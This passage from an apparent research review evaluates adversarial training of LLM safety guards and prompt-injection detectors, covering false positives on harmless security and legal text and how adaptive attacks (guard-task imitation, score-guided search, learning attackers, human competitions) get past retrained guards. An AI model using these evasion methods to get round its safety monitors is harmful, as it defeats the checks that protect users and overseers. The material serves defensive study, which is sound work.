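DARWIN's harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench, so testing its guard on OR-Bench would mostly measure how well the guard had learned that collection. XSTest is a separate collection, but its harmless prompts also sound dangerous, so training on OR-Bench prepares a guard well for it. DARWIN's guard allowed 97.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts but only 80.0% of those in JBB-Benign. The overlap between training and test data is more direct for InjecGuard, whose training data includes all 450 XSTest prompts.

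XSTest and OR-Bench also consist mostly of plainly worded prompts, so a guard could flag every piece of role-play and every encoded string and still do well on both. To find this over-blocking, a developer needs disguised benign prompts, preferably in styles the guard did not train on. DARWIN's developers trained on disguised benign prompts but reported no test on them. WildGuard's developers ran such a test and found very few refusals, but they disguised the test prompts with the same tool they had used on their training prompts.

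### Harmless text that nobody wrote for a test

Shire and Kim tested whether training on harmless text that resembles attacks also helps with text from other sources. They collected 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics from public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote another 600 harmless prompts with features typical of attacks. They then trained three injection detectors on 27,093 other prompts.

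The best detector, a DeBERTa encoder, had an F1 of 98.8 on ordinary test prompts and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. But it flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts that the researchers collected and 48% of those they wrote themselves. Wrong labels can't explain these rates, because a second person who relabelled 200 of the security-related prompts without seeing the first labels disagreed only once about whether a prompt was harmless.

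Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for each detector, and none kept F1 at 95 or above while flagging 10% or less of the collected prompts. The lowest rate the DeBERTa detector could reach at that F1 was 22.6% on average. In one training run, it confidently misclassified almost a third of the harmless look-alikes, giving them scores of 0.9 or higher.

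The detector flagged more harmless text when the formatting was unusual. It flagged 38% of the harmless look-alikes in their normal form, but 81% after the researchers wrapped them in a data format, surrounded them with filler, or put an official-looking prefix in front.

Shire and Kim then applied the standard fix, adding harmless look-alikes to the training data. This removed nearly all the false alarms on the prompts they had written. On the collected prompts, the false-alarm rate stayed far above 10%, and adding more look-alikes did not eliminate the difference. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise the researchers' style of harmless prompt. Training on harmless prompts from the public collections might work better, but the researchers did not try it.

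### One million prompts a day

Even a low false positive rate produces many errors when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose a service receives one million prompts a day, 0.1% of them harmful, and its guard has a recall of 95%. The guard catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful prompts, but for each percentage point of its false positive rate, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are correct |
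|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 3% | 29,970 | 3% |

Suppose that adversarial training raises recall from 95% to 99% but also raises the false positive rate from 1% to 3%. The guard catches 40 more harmful prompts a day and flags 19,980 more harmless ones, about 500 for each extra catch. If a flag only sends the prompt to a slower, better model, the main effect is extra computation. If it blocks the prompt, almost 20,000 more people a day may get no answer.

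### Who gets blocked

An average false positive rate can hide how unevenly false alarms fall on users. Suppose 1% of a service's harmless prompts are about security, and the guard has the same false positive rates as Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector, 31% on those prompts and 1.2% on the rest. The overall rate would be about 1.5%, but security researchers and others asking about the topic would get a fifth of all false alarms. Their real share may be lower, because Shire and Kim selected prompts likely to confuse a detector.

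Lawyers may have a similar problem. Two of the detectors in the study flagged about 25% of harmless legal text from European Court of Human Rights cases, but for one of them the rate varied widely between training runs.

The same two detectors flagged less than 0.2% of harmless medical questions. This result should give clinicians little reassurance, because these detectors screen for prompt injections. A doctor's question about a lethal dose doesn't resemble a prompt injection, but a guard that screens for self-harm could easily flag it.

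There is little evidence about how over-blocking affects fiction writers. Shire and Kim's 600 written prompts include 75 about fiction and harmless role-play, but the 48% false positive rate covers all eight kinds of prompt together. Fiction is still an obvious risk because many jailbreaks use invented scenes and characters. The evidence about dialect speakers comes from older research on hate-speech classifiers, some of which wrongly flagged posts in African American English more often than other posts. Adversarial training could make this worse if unusual spelling appears mainly in attacks, but the studies of over-blocking described here did not test this.

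### Comparing recall at the same false positive rate

Retraining can shift all of a guard's scores, so a threshold of 0.5 may be stricter for one version than for another. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random starting point, and the threshold with the best F1 on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Two guards tested at 0.5 can therefore differ in recall just because one flags more text, both harmful and harmless.

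Comparing guards at the same false positive rate avoids this problem. InjecGuard's version with 500 added sentences caught more attacks than the version with 2,000, but it passed less harmless text. Either version might catch more attacks if both had the same false positive rate.

The false positive rate depends on which harmless texts are tested. A threshold that blocks 1% of everyday questions can still block a third of harmless prompts about security. The developer should report separate rates for disguised benign prompts and for harmless prompts on the topics the guard is most likely to block. If the retrained guard catches no more attacks than the old one at the same false positive rate, the developer could have caught as many by lowering the old guard's threshold.

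## Do the gains hold when the attacker targets the retrained guard?

The gains mostly do not hold when the attacker targets the retrained guard. Retraining makes a guard much better at stopping attacks like those it trained on, and often new variants of them. But in the most direct test so far, an attacker who could query the retrained guard and learn from its answers still got most requests past it. The evidence is easy to misread because some studies of robustness test known attacks, some test new variants, and only a few test an attacker fitted to the particular guard.

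### Newly written prompts

Guards can handle known attacks well. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that AutoDAN-style jailbreak templates changed the verdict of an encoder trained on WildGuard's data only 1% of the time. The paper attributes this to similar patterns in the training data.

The mildest test beyond that uses newly written prompts, whose author doesn't need to have seen the guard. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten off-the-shelf guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections, including JailbreakBench, and 145 new ones. The new prompts mostly present harmful requests as business or research questions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

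This comparison is skewed because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guard that let everything through would score about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap unrelated to novelty. Young also reports each guard's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, which allows a fairer comparison. The last two columns below estimate the share of harmful prompts each guard caught, assuming it did equally well on the harmless prompts in both sets.

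| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
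| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

For the larger Llama Guard 3, the gap shrinks from 26 points to about 3, so the mix of prompts explains nearly all of the original gap. For Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, the gap is still about 61 and 46 points, respectively. The guards that caught the most public attacks also had the largest drops on new ones.

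Young recommends judging guards mainly by how small this gap is, and by that measure Granite Guardian 3.2 comes first. But it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and classified only 66% of the harmless ones correctly. The gap alone doesn't measure accuracy, since a guard that guessed at random would have no gap. In more than a tenth of its responses, Granite Guardian 3.2 also answered the prompt instead of judging it, a problem it shared with Nemotron Safety.

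Guards may also be right not to flag some of the new prompts. One published example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many policies would allow. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but the study is still good evidence that catching known attacks does not guarantee catching harmful requests in an unfamiliar style. It did not test attackers who tailor their prompts to a particular guard, because every guard received the same fixed prompts.

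### Training against imitations of the guard's task

Attack families held out of training give a more controlled test of new variants. In *DARWIN*, repeated attacking and retraining cut the success rate of held-out attacks from 54% to 26%. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) is the most informative case because it tests the same retrained guard against known attacks, new variants and an attacker fitted to that guard.

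The attack adds text that imitates the guard's own task. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and readable, so the model behind the guard would receive it in full. Kanwat tried many forms of imitation on five guards, including Shieldstral, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Each guard let through at least 93% of the requests it normally flags when Kanwat used the form that worked best against it.

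These rates leave out harmful prompts that a guard misses even without an attack. Shieldstral flagged only 47% of the harmful prompts in the main test when they were not altered. Kanwat also counted an attack as successful if it got past the guard, without checking whether a chat model would have answered.

To repair Shieldstral, Kanwat trained it to give a text at least the score that the original guard gave its most harmful part. If $c$ is the whole text, $S(c)$ its parts and $f_0$ the original guard's score, the training target is

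$$\text{target}(c) = \max\left(f_0(c),\; \max_{s \in S(c)} f_0(s)\right).$$

Suppose the original guard scores a harmful request at 0.97 on its own, the added text at 0.01, and the two together at 0.03. The target for the combination is 0.97, so the guard is trained not to lower the score when harmless text is added. An ordinary prompt has no separate parts, so its target is its original score. The guard therefore keeps its old scores on ordinary text, including the wrong ones.

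Kanwat's training set had 16,250 examples. Of these, 15,000 came from 5,000 harmful and harmless prompts, each included once in plain form and twice in altered form. Nearly all the altered versions contained an imitation. The other 1,250 were harmless texts with a similar layout, such as forms and chat logs. Training took about 17 minutes on one graphics card.

The table shows how often attacks got past the guard. Ranges cover two training runs.

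| Attacks | Original Shieldstral | Retrained Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of imitation used in training | 87.9% | 1.0–1.8% |
| Held-out kinds, with fixed wording | 85.1% | 1.2–2.0% |
| Held-out kinds, with held-out wording | 75.0% | 0.8–1.6% |

The retrained guard did as well on new variants as on familiar ones. Kanwat also tried a filter that looks for a fixed list of suspicious patterns. It stopped every kind of attack used in training but let through 23.2% of the held-out ones. The filter and Shieldstral's own flags together also blocked 59% of a set of harmless texts with a similar layout, compared with 5% for the retrained guard. So Shieldstral learned something broader than a list of patterns. However, the held-out variants all belonged to one type of attack and had the imitation in the same place in the text.

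### What the repair cost

Retraining had only small side effects on Shieldstral. Recall on ordinary harmful prompts fell from 47.1% to between 46.4% and 46.7%, and the false positive rate fell from 5.9% to between 5.2% and 5.3%. The guard flagged 0.7% of harmless texts that contained a harmless imitation, up from 0.2%. The test was too small for Kanwat to rule out a larger drop in performance. For a closely related version of the guard, the true change in recall could have been anywhere from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.8.

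The same training caused a larger rise in false positives on Llama Guard 3 than on Shieldstral. It cut attack success on held-out variants from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the share of harmless texts with a harmless imitation that the guard flagged rose from 2.4% to 22.5%. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 10.5% to 25.9%. Kanwat does not know why these two guards differed so much from Shieldstral. The increase seems limited to close imitations, because Llama Guard 3 flagged about as many ordinary prompts and harmless forms as before. Developers whose users often paste in material about guard models would notice it most.

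Kanwat also ran plain adversarial training, using the same examples but with "harmful" and "harmless" labels in place of the original guard's scores. The resulting guard did as well as the other method on held-out kinds of imitation with fixed wording, letting through about 1% of attacks. Its recall on ordinary harmful prompts rose to about 84%, but its false positive rate more than doubled, to between 12.6% and 14.9%.

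But this version had a new weakness when the harmful text was inside the imitation. The original guard had flagged all such texts, while the guard with plain adversarial training flagged only about 8% of them. It had apparently learned to ignore imitations instead of judging what they contained. The guard trained on the original scores still flagged all of these texts. The two repairs would have looked equally good if tested only on the attack used in training.

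### A search guided by the guard's score

Kanwat then attacked the retrained guard directly, using 50 harmful requests that it normally flags. One attack tried a fixed list of 654 variants and 30 random alterations, regardless of the results. Another searched for up to 300 tries per request, using the guard's score to choose the next change. As a control, Kanwat ran the same search but added only harmless text, with no imitation.

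| Attack | Requests past the original guard | Requests past the retrained guard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of variants | 50 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Search guided by the score | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Same search, harmless text only | 35 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

The retrained guard held up well against the list but hardly at all against the guided search. Another attack, using the guard's weights, beat it on all 20 requests Kanwat tried. The guard withstood every attack on only one of the 50 requests. With so few requests, the guided search's true success rate could be between about 84% and 98%, but even 84% is far above the roughly 1% in the tests on held-out variants.

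All 26 requests that got through in the control, with harmless text alone, were among the 47 that got through in the full search. The attack that Kanwat had trained the guard to resist was therefore unnecessary for about half of the search's successes. Suitable harmless text could lower Shieldstral's score both before and after the training. The other 21 requests got through only when the search included imitations. Most of the 47 successful attacks arranged the text in a way that training had rarely covered.

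Training helped against an attacker with a single try. In the control, the first piece of harmless text, drawn before the search had any scores to use, got 28% of the requests past the original guard and 6% past the retrained one. The search then removed much of the retrained guard's advantage.

Kanwat also built a version of the retrained guard that uses tokens users cannot produce to mark the start and end of the text it judges. On held-out variants, the markers changed attack success by less than a point. Against the guided search, they cut successful attacks from 47 to 34. The drop is uncertain because each guard was trained only once, but a developer who tested only with fixed attacks would have seen little reason to add the markers.

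### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker with a 1.6% success rate per attempt is more likely to succeed at least once if they can retry. The table shows the chance of at least one success for the lowest and highest rates from Kanwat's test with held-out wording, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Success per attempt | 60 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 38% | 91% |
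| 1.6% | 62% | 99% |

These figures are a poor guide to the actual results. Kanwat's fixed list, with 684 attempts per request, succeeded on 8% of requests. If those attempts had been independent, even the lower rate would have produced at least one success on more than 99% of requests.

The attempts were therefore far from independent. An average rate of 0.8% could arise, for example, if one variant in ten worked on 8% of the requests and none worked on the other 92%. Repeating the list would then not help an attacker with that 92%.

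The guided search made fewer than half as many attempts and succeeded on almost twelve times as many requests. Feedback from each attempt therefore seems to have mattered much more than the number of attempts. However, the guided search also had a larger supply of harmless text, which may explain part of its success, since every successful attack on the retrained guard used that supply. Kanwat did not separate the two effects by testing random choices from the same supply.

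Kanwat did not test an attacker who sees only the retrained guard's verdicts. A company that keeps its guard private could make successful attacks harder to find by hiding the guard's score and limiting repeated attempts.

### Automated search against injection detectors

Nasr and colleagues found a similar weakness in four prompt injection detectors. Unlike in Kanwat's tests, an attack succeeded only if the text got past the detector and an AI agent carried out the injected instructions.

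The team used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. A language model generated injections and used the responses from the agent and the detector, including the detector's confidence score, to try again up to 800 times. The table shows the results for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, and its last column shows how many legitimate tasks the agent completed. Model Armor is a commercial service from Google.

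| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Legitimate tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on the Gemini agent, but the search still succeeded 71% of the time. It was the most resistant of the four detectors, but the agent completed only about half as many legitimate tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage over the others if it were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

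The lower rates for GPT-5 Mini are mostly due to the agent. The search succeeded against it 75% of the time both with no detector and with Prompt Guard 2. The figure for Protect AI is not quite comparable with the others because the team left out some tasks that this detector made impossible.

The detectors did slow the attacker down. When the search succeeded against the Gemini agent, it typically needed 13 attempts without a detector, 21 with Prompt Guard 2 and 46 with PIGuard. The extra attempts may deter casual attackers, but they add little work for an automated search.

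Nasr and colleagues showed that detectors trained on known attacks can offer little protection from an attacker who tailors attacks to those detectors. They did not retrain the detectors, so their results don't show how much another round of training would have helped.

### Guards for harmful content under optimisation

Guards for harmful content have also done badly when an attacker optimises against them. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compares a standard attack, which uses a chat model's weights to construct its prompts, with a version that also lowers the guard's harm score. Llama Guard 3 caught every prompt from the standard attack but only 2% from the version that also targeted the guard. Llama Guard 4's detection rate fell from 92% to 0%, and Prompt Guard 2's fell from 61% to 0%.

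WildGuard did better, catching 11 of the 50 prompts in the fitted attack. The paper's own detector, LADE, caught 24. The developers then added examples of successful evasion to LADE's training data and ran the fitted attack again on the retrained detector. They report that the extra training still helped, which is modest evidence that some gains can hold when the attack is re-optimised. They tested only one fitted attack, and they warn that the extra training does not guarantee robustness to others.

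Those attackers could inspect the guard's weights. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that saw only the chat model's replies, which were empty when the guard blocked a prompt. The attacker was a language model that updated its own weights as it learned which prompts worked.

The team attacked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with requests from HarmBench, allowing 120 attempts at each. For comparison, a second attacker started from the same model and had the same number of attempts but did not learn from them.

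| Guard | One attempt | 120 attempts without learning | 120 attempts with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.0% | 50.5% | 63.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 6.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 4.5% | 45.5% | 59.0% |

Each of the three guards cut the learning attacker's success by 14.5 to 18.5 points. But with a guard in place, this attacker still did almost as well as the non-learning attacker did without one.

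The absolute rates are probably too high, because they depend on an automated judge that Hu and colleagues also used to train the attacker. In a related test without a guard, the learning attacker's success rate fell from 66.0% to 45.5% when a different model judged the same answers, though the attacker kept its lead.

The experiment tested released guards without retraining them on the attacker's successes, so it measures what a persistent attacker can do to current guards. Guards repeatedly retrained against the same attacker might do better.

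### Defences that appeared to hold

Some developers have tested their own defences against adaptive attackers and reported that the attacks rarely succeeded. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a carefully written prompt telling it to find and remove injections before an agent read the text. On AgentDojo, an adaptive attack succeeded 0.34% of the time. PromptArmor uses a prompted general model rather than a trained guard, but the result would still be important if the attacker was strong.

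Shi and colleagues attacked the agents with a fuzzer, a program that generates many variations of attack templates and keeps the most successful ones. They ran it once against unprotected agents and once against agents protected by PromptArmor, and kept the five best templates from each run.

| Templates developed against | Success on unprotected agents | Success on protected agents | Injections PromptArmor missed |
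|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agents | 70.5% | 0% | 4.9% |
| Agents with PromptArmor | 37.0% | 0.34% | 2.3% |

PromptArmor missed a smaller share of the adapted injections than of the others, even though adapting to a detector should make an attacker harder to detect. The adapted templates were also only about half as effective when no defence was present. This is probably because the fuzzer learned from successful attempts, and PromptArmor allowed almost none. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by also scoring failed attempts, so they could identify which had come closest to succeeding. The PromptArmor result is therefore good evidence about known injections and their variants, but weak evidence about an attacker who adapts to the detector.

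PIGuard also appeared robust in *CausalArmor* (2026), where it cut attack success on a Gemini 3 Pro agent from 88.9% to 5.6%, while the agent's performance on legitimate tasks fell from 73.6% to 55.1%. The paper calls the attacker adaptive, and it could read the conversation and tailor its instructions to it, but the paper does not describe it as using PIGuard's scores. When Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker those scores, it succeeded against PIGuard 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the agent's model. The two attackers were clearly adaptive in different senses, though the studies' agents and tasks also differed.

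*PIShield* (2025) is harder to dismiss because its test attacker had full access to both the detector, a simple classifier, and the language model whose internal activations it reads. The attacker tried to make injected text look harmless to the detector while still making the agent's model obey it. PIShield reports that the detector consistently missed few of these attacks, apparently because text that steered the model more strongly was also easier to detect. If so, an attacker can't achieve both aims.

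A similar result for another detector, Data Sentinel, did not last. It was trained with a min-max objective meant to prepare it for adaptive attackers, and in its original evaluation, it missed almost none of their injections. Nasr and colleagues then attacked it with a language model trained by reinforcement learning and got past it in every case. That attacker did badly at first and improved sharply after a few partial successes, so a short test could easily have missed the weakness. PIShield needs the same kind of test from people who didn't build it.

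### Human attackers

People are still the hardest attackers to defend against. Nasr and colleagues ran a public competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants wrote injections by hand against agents with various defences. In 29 scenarios, participants and the automated search attacked the same system. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

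The comparison favours the participants, because many people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. The scenarios also included defences other than detectors. The result is strong evidence of what a crowd can do to a defended system, but weaker evidence that a typical skilled person beats an automated search.

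The success rate of single attempts in the competition can also be misleading. In one scenario, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent protected by Prompt Guard 2, compared with 9.3% against the same agent without it. A detector that only blocks text should not make an agent easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted attacks that worked. Against GPT-5 Mini with the same detector, only about 1% of submissions succeeded.

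Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, which gave them a lot of feedback. But they did not know that a detector might be in place, so they did not deliberately adapt their attacks to it.

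## Why does training on some attacks leave others open?

A guard that has learned to stop one set of attacks can miss others for three reasons. Its training data may contain nothing like the new attack. The guard may be too weak to work out what a disguised request means, even though the model it protects can. Or the guard may never receive the information that would show the text is harmful. More adversarial training helps mainly with gaps in the data, so a developer needs to know what caused a failure.

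### Gaps in the training data

Suppose a guard catches all 1,000 test attacks from one attack generator. If the attacks are a random sample, the developer can be 95% confident that the guard misses fewer than about 0.3% of that generator's attacks. The test doesn't limit how many attacks the guard might miss from a different generator, which attackers can use.

For example, the small, fast guard in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) caught all 60 harmful prompts with optimised suffixes and all 100 harmful prompts in Base64, which a separate program decoded first. It caught none of 60 prompts from a third attack family, whose average score was 0.05 against a threshold of 0.25. The paper reports that a threshold of 0.03 catches all 60 without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts. But it also reports that most of the 60 scored around 0.02, below that threshold, so the two statements conflict. In any case,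 a developer would have to know about the attack family to choose a threshold for it.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into the two steps of the min-max objective. The inner step searches for the worst version of each text, and the outer step averages over all the texts the model might receive. Developers have worked hard on the inner search, but they replace the outer average with one over a small, fixed dataset. A model can therefore resist every small change to its training prompts and still fail on a plain translation of one.

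To improve the outer step, the team used a language model that can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful answer, it writes varied prompts likely to lead to that answer. The team trained chat models on these prompts while altering the prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their tokens. The table shows attack success rates for a Llama 3 model on 100 harmful requests. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of five attacks succeeded.

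| Training | Optimised suffixes | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Disturbed deeper layers | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Disturbed embeddings and text attacks | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts and disturbed embeddings | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

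Each kind of training mostly left the model open to attacks it did not cover. The new method's rate in the last column is low partly because the same technique produced both the training prompts and the hardest test prompts. Still, variety in the training prompts clearly mattered. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16, the success rate of such attacks fell from 54% to 22%. The prompts also had to be effective. Training on the 16 weakest of 1,000 candidates for each request left the rate at 61%, worse than training on one strong prompt.

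The gain came with a drop in the Llama model's helpfulness score on XSTest, from 0.66 to 0.46, the same as with disturbed embeddings alone. These are chat models, which learn to refuse, but a guard's training set has the same kind of gaps.

### When the model understands more than the guard

The large model behind a guard can sometimes understand a disguised prompt that the guard cannot, as with the spaced-out letters that got past Prompt Guard. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can exploit this gap in deployed chat products, and that reasoning filters could close it only by taking 3 to 70 times as long.

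Some failures come from a gap in training rather than in ability. In Kanwat's attacks on Shieldstral, the harmful request stayed in plain words, and retraining stopped most held-out variants without making the guard larger. Shieldstral could evidently read these requests but had not learned to ignore the text around them.

Disguises can make the task harder for the protected model too. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly in their normal form, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that disguised both the questions and the answers. An attacker who hides a request this way may get a worse answer. The large difference between the two attacks suggests that other attacks could impair the model less.

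### When the text alone does not settle the label

Some texts have no correct label on their own. The sentence "Please send the invoice to our accountant at the address below" is harmless in an email if a colleague wrote it, but it is a prompt injection if an attacker planted it. Suppose a detector receives this sentence 1,000 times, ten of them from attackers. Flagging it raises 990 false alarms, while allowing it misses all ten attacks. No training can improve on this if the detector receives only the sentence.

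Nasr and colleagues found that many injections that evaded detectors were not obviously harmful and contained no clear attempt to override the user. They argue that a detector that sees such text out of context could not flag it without raising many more false alarms.

Guards for harmful content have a similar problem. Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in terms that made sense only with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with one that reads the response together with the prompt.

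Paid attackers then tested both systems with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of these questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, so the rate roughly halved. If the two systems were equally robust, a difference at least this favourable to the new one would arise about a quarter of the time. The argument for giving a guard more context is sound, but this test is weak evidence of how much it helps.

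### What image classification taught

Image researchers learned early that training on weak attacks gives little protection. One attack that takes little compute is to follow an image classifier's gradient for a single step. Mądry and colleagues found that when the allowed changes were large, networks trained on such attacks learned to recognise their narrow range of patterns and had no robustness against an attack that took many smaller steps.

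Training on the many-step attack, recomputed against the current network throughout training, worked much better. Even the one-step attack cut an ordinary handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The network trained on the many-step attack kept 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks in the study.

That robustness had limits. On digits, accuracy dropped sharply once changes went a little beyond the size used in training. On colour photographs with no attack, accuracy was 87.3% after adversarial training, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Small networks that could learn to classify ordinary images gave the same answer for every image when Mądry and colleagues trained them against the strong attack. A very small guard model might fail in a similar way.

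Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern in language models. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, but the researchers' own adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. They conclude that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when it optimises the attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack it searches. Attack-and-retrain loops for guards partly meet this condition, but they search a pool of known strategies rather than a clearly bounded set.

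Such a set is hard to define for language, which has no equivalent of a slight change to every pixel. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that someone attacking a chatbot has no reason to keep the change unnoticeable. The added text can even be longer than the request. A disguise only has to leave the request understandable to the model behind the guard.

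Searching even a narrow set is difficult. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker can choose a 20-token suffix in about $10^{90}$ ways.

### Small changes to embeddings

One substitute for a small change to an image is a small change to a prompt's embeddings. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this approach to train chat models. For a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$, the attack adjusts a disturbance $\delta$ in ten steps:

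$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{\delta} \log f(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^t)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The gradient $\nabla_\delta$ gives the direction to change each number to make that answer more likely. The attack can move each token's embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size, depending on the model. Training then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, even with the embeddings moved. One version also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

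The main advantage of this method is speed. It needs 10 forward passes through the model to produce one attack, while an earlier method that searched for actual text needed 2,565. Training overall took at least 299 times less computation. The resulting model was also more robust to the automated attacker PAIR, which succeeded 10% of the time against it and 40% of the time against a model trained with the earlier method.

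None of the main attacks succeeded on another small model, but with only 40 test requests, the true success rate for any one attack could still be about 7%. The disturbances were essential, because the same fine-tuning without them gave no extra robustness.

Later theory helps explain why training on changes that match no real text can protect against attacks that do. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified language model and derives a bound on its error under text attacks. The bound falls as the changes used in training get larger. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related result that training on text suffixes of one length protects against much longer ones. The protected length grows with the square of the training length. This helps against added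 strings but doesn't cover rewording.

None of this guarantees that a model will resist real prompts. The search finds a harmful disturbance but does not prove that it is the worst one, and the tests by Hu and colleagues show that much can lie outside the area searched. They also removed the limit on the disturbance's size and controlled its strength only by the number of steps, which gives up the clear boundary that made the comparison with images attractive. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* tries to cover more kinds of harmful behaviour and reports better robustness without excessive refusals, but its evidence also comes from tests rather than a proof.

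### A filter with a guarantee

A certified filter comes with a proof that covers every attack in a defined set, including those nobody has tried. Kumar and colleagues built one called erase-and-check, which can use any guard. It removes tokens from a prompt, runs the guard on each shortened version, and flags the prompt if the guard flags any version. If $f$ is the guard's verdict (1 for harmful and 0 for safe) and $E_d(x)$ contains the prompt $x$ and its versions with up to $d$ tokens removed, the filter's verdict is

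$$g(x) = \max_{e \in E_d(x)} f(e).$$

Suppose an attacker adds four tokens to the end of a harmful request. The filter removes one token from the end, then two, three and four. Removing all four leaves the original request, so if the guard flags that request on its own, the filter must flag the attack. The same reasoning covers any added text of up to $d$ tokens.

The filter's guaranteed recall is therefore at least the guard's recall on unaltered requests. On harmful requests from AdvBench, that recall was 92% with a prompted Llama 2 model and 100% with a small encoder trained for the task. Without erasing, the same encoder detected none of the harmful prompts after an optimiser added 20 tokens to each.

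The number of versions the guard must check depends on where the attacker can add tokens. The table shows this number for a 30-token prompt if the attacker may have added up to six of those tokens.

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 166 |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,212 |

Erasing up to six scattered tokens raised the encoder's average time per prompt from 0.01 seconds to 28 seconds. Each extra version checked also makes a false alarm more likely. If the guard wrongly flagged 0.1% of versions independently, checking 166 versions of each prompt would flag about 15% of harmless prompts. Its errors are not independent, however, and Kumar and colleagues trained the encoder to pass shortened harmless prompts. It still passed at least 98% of the harmless prompts in their tests.

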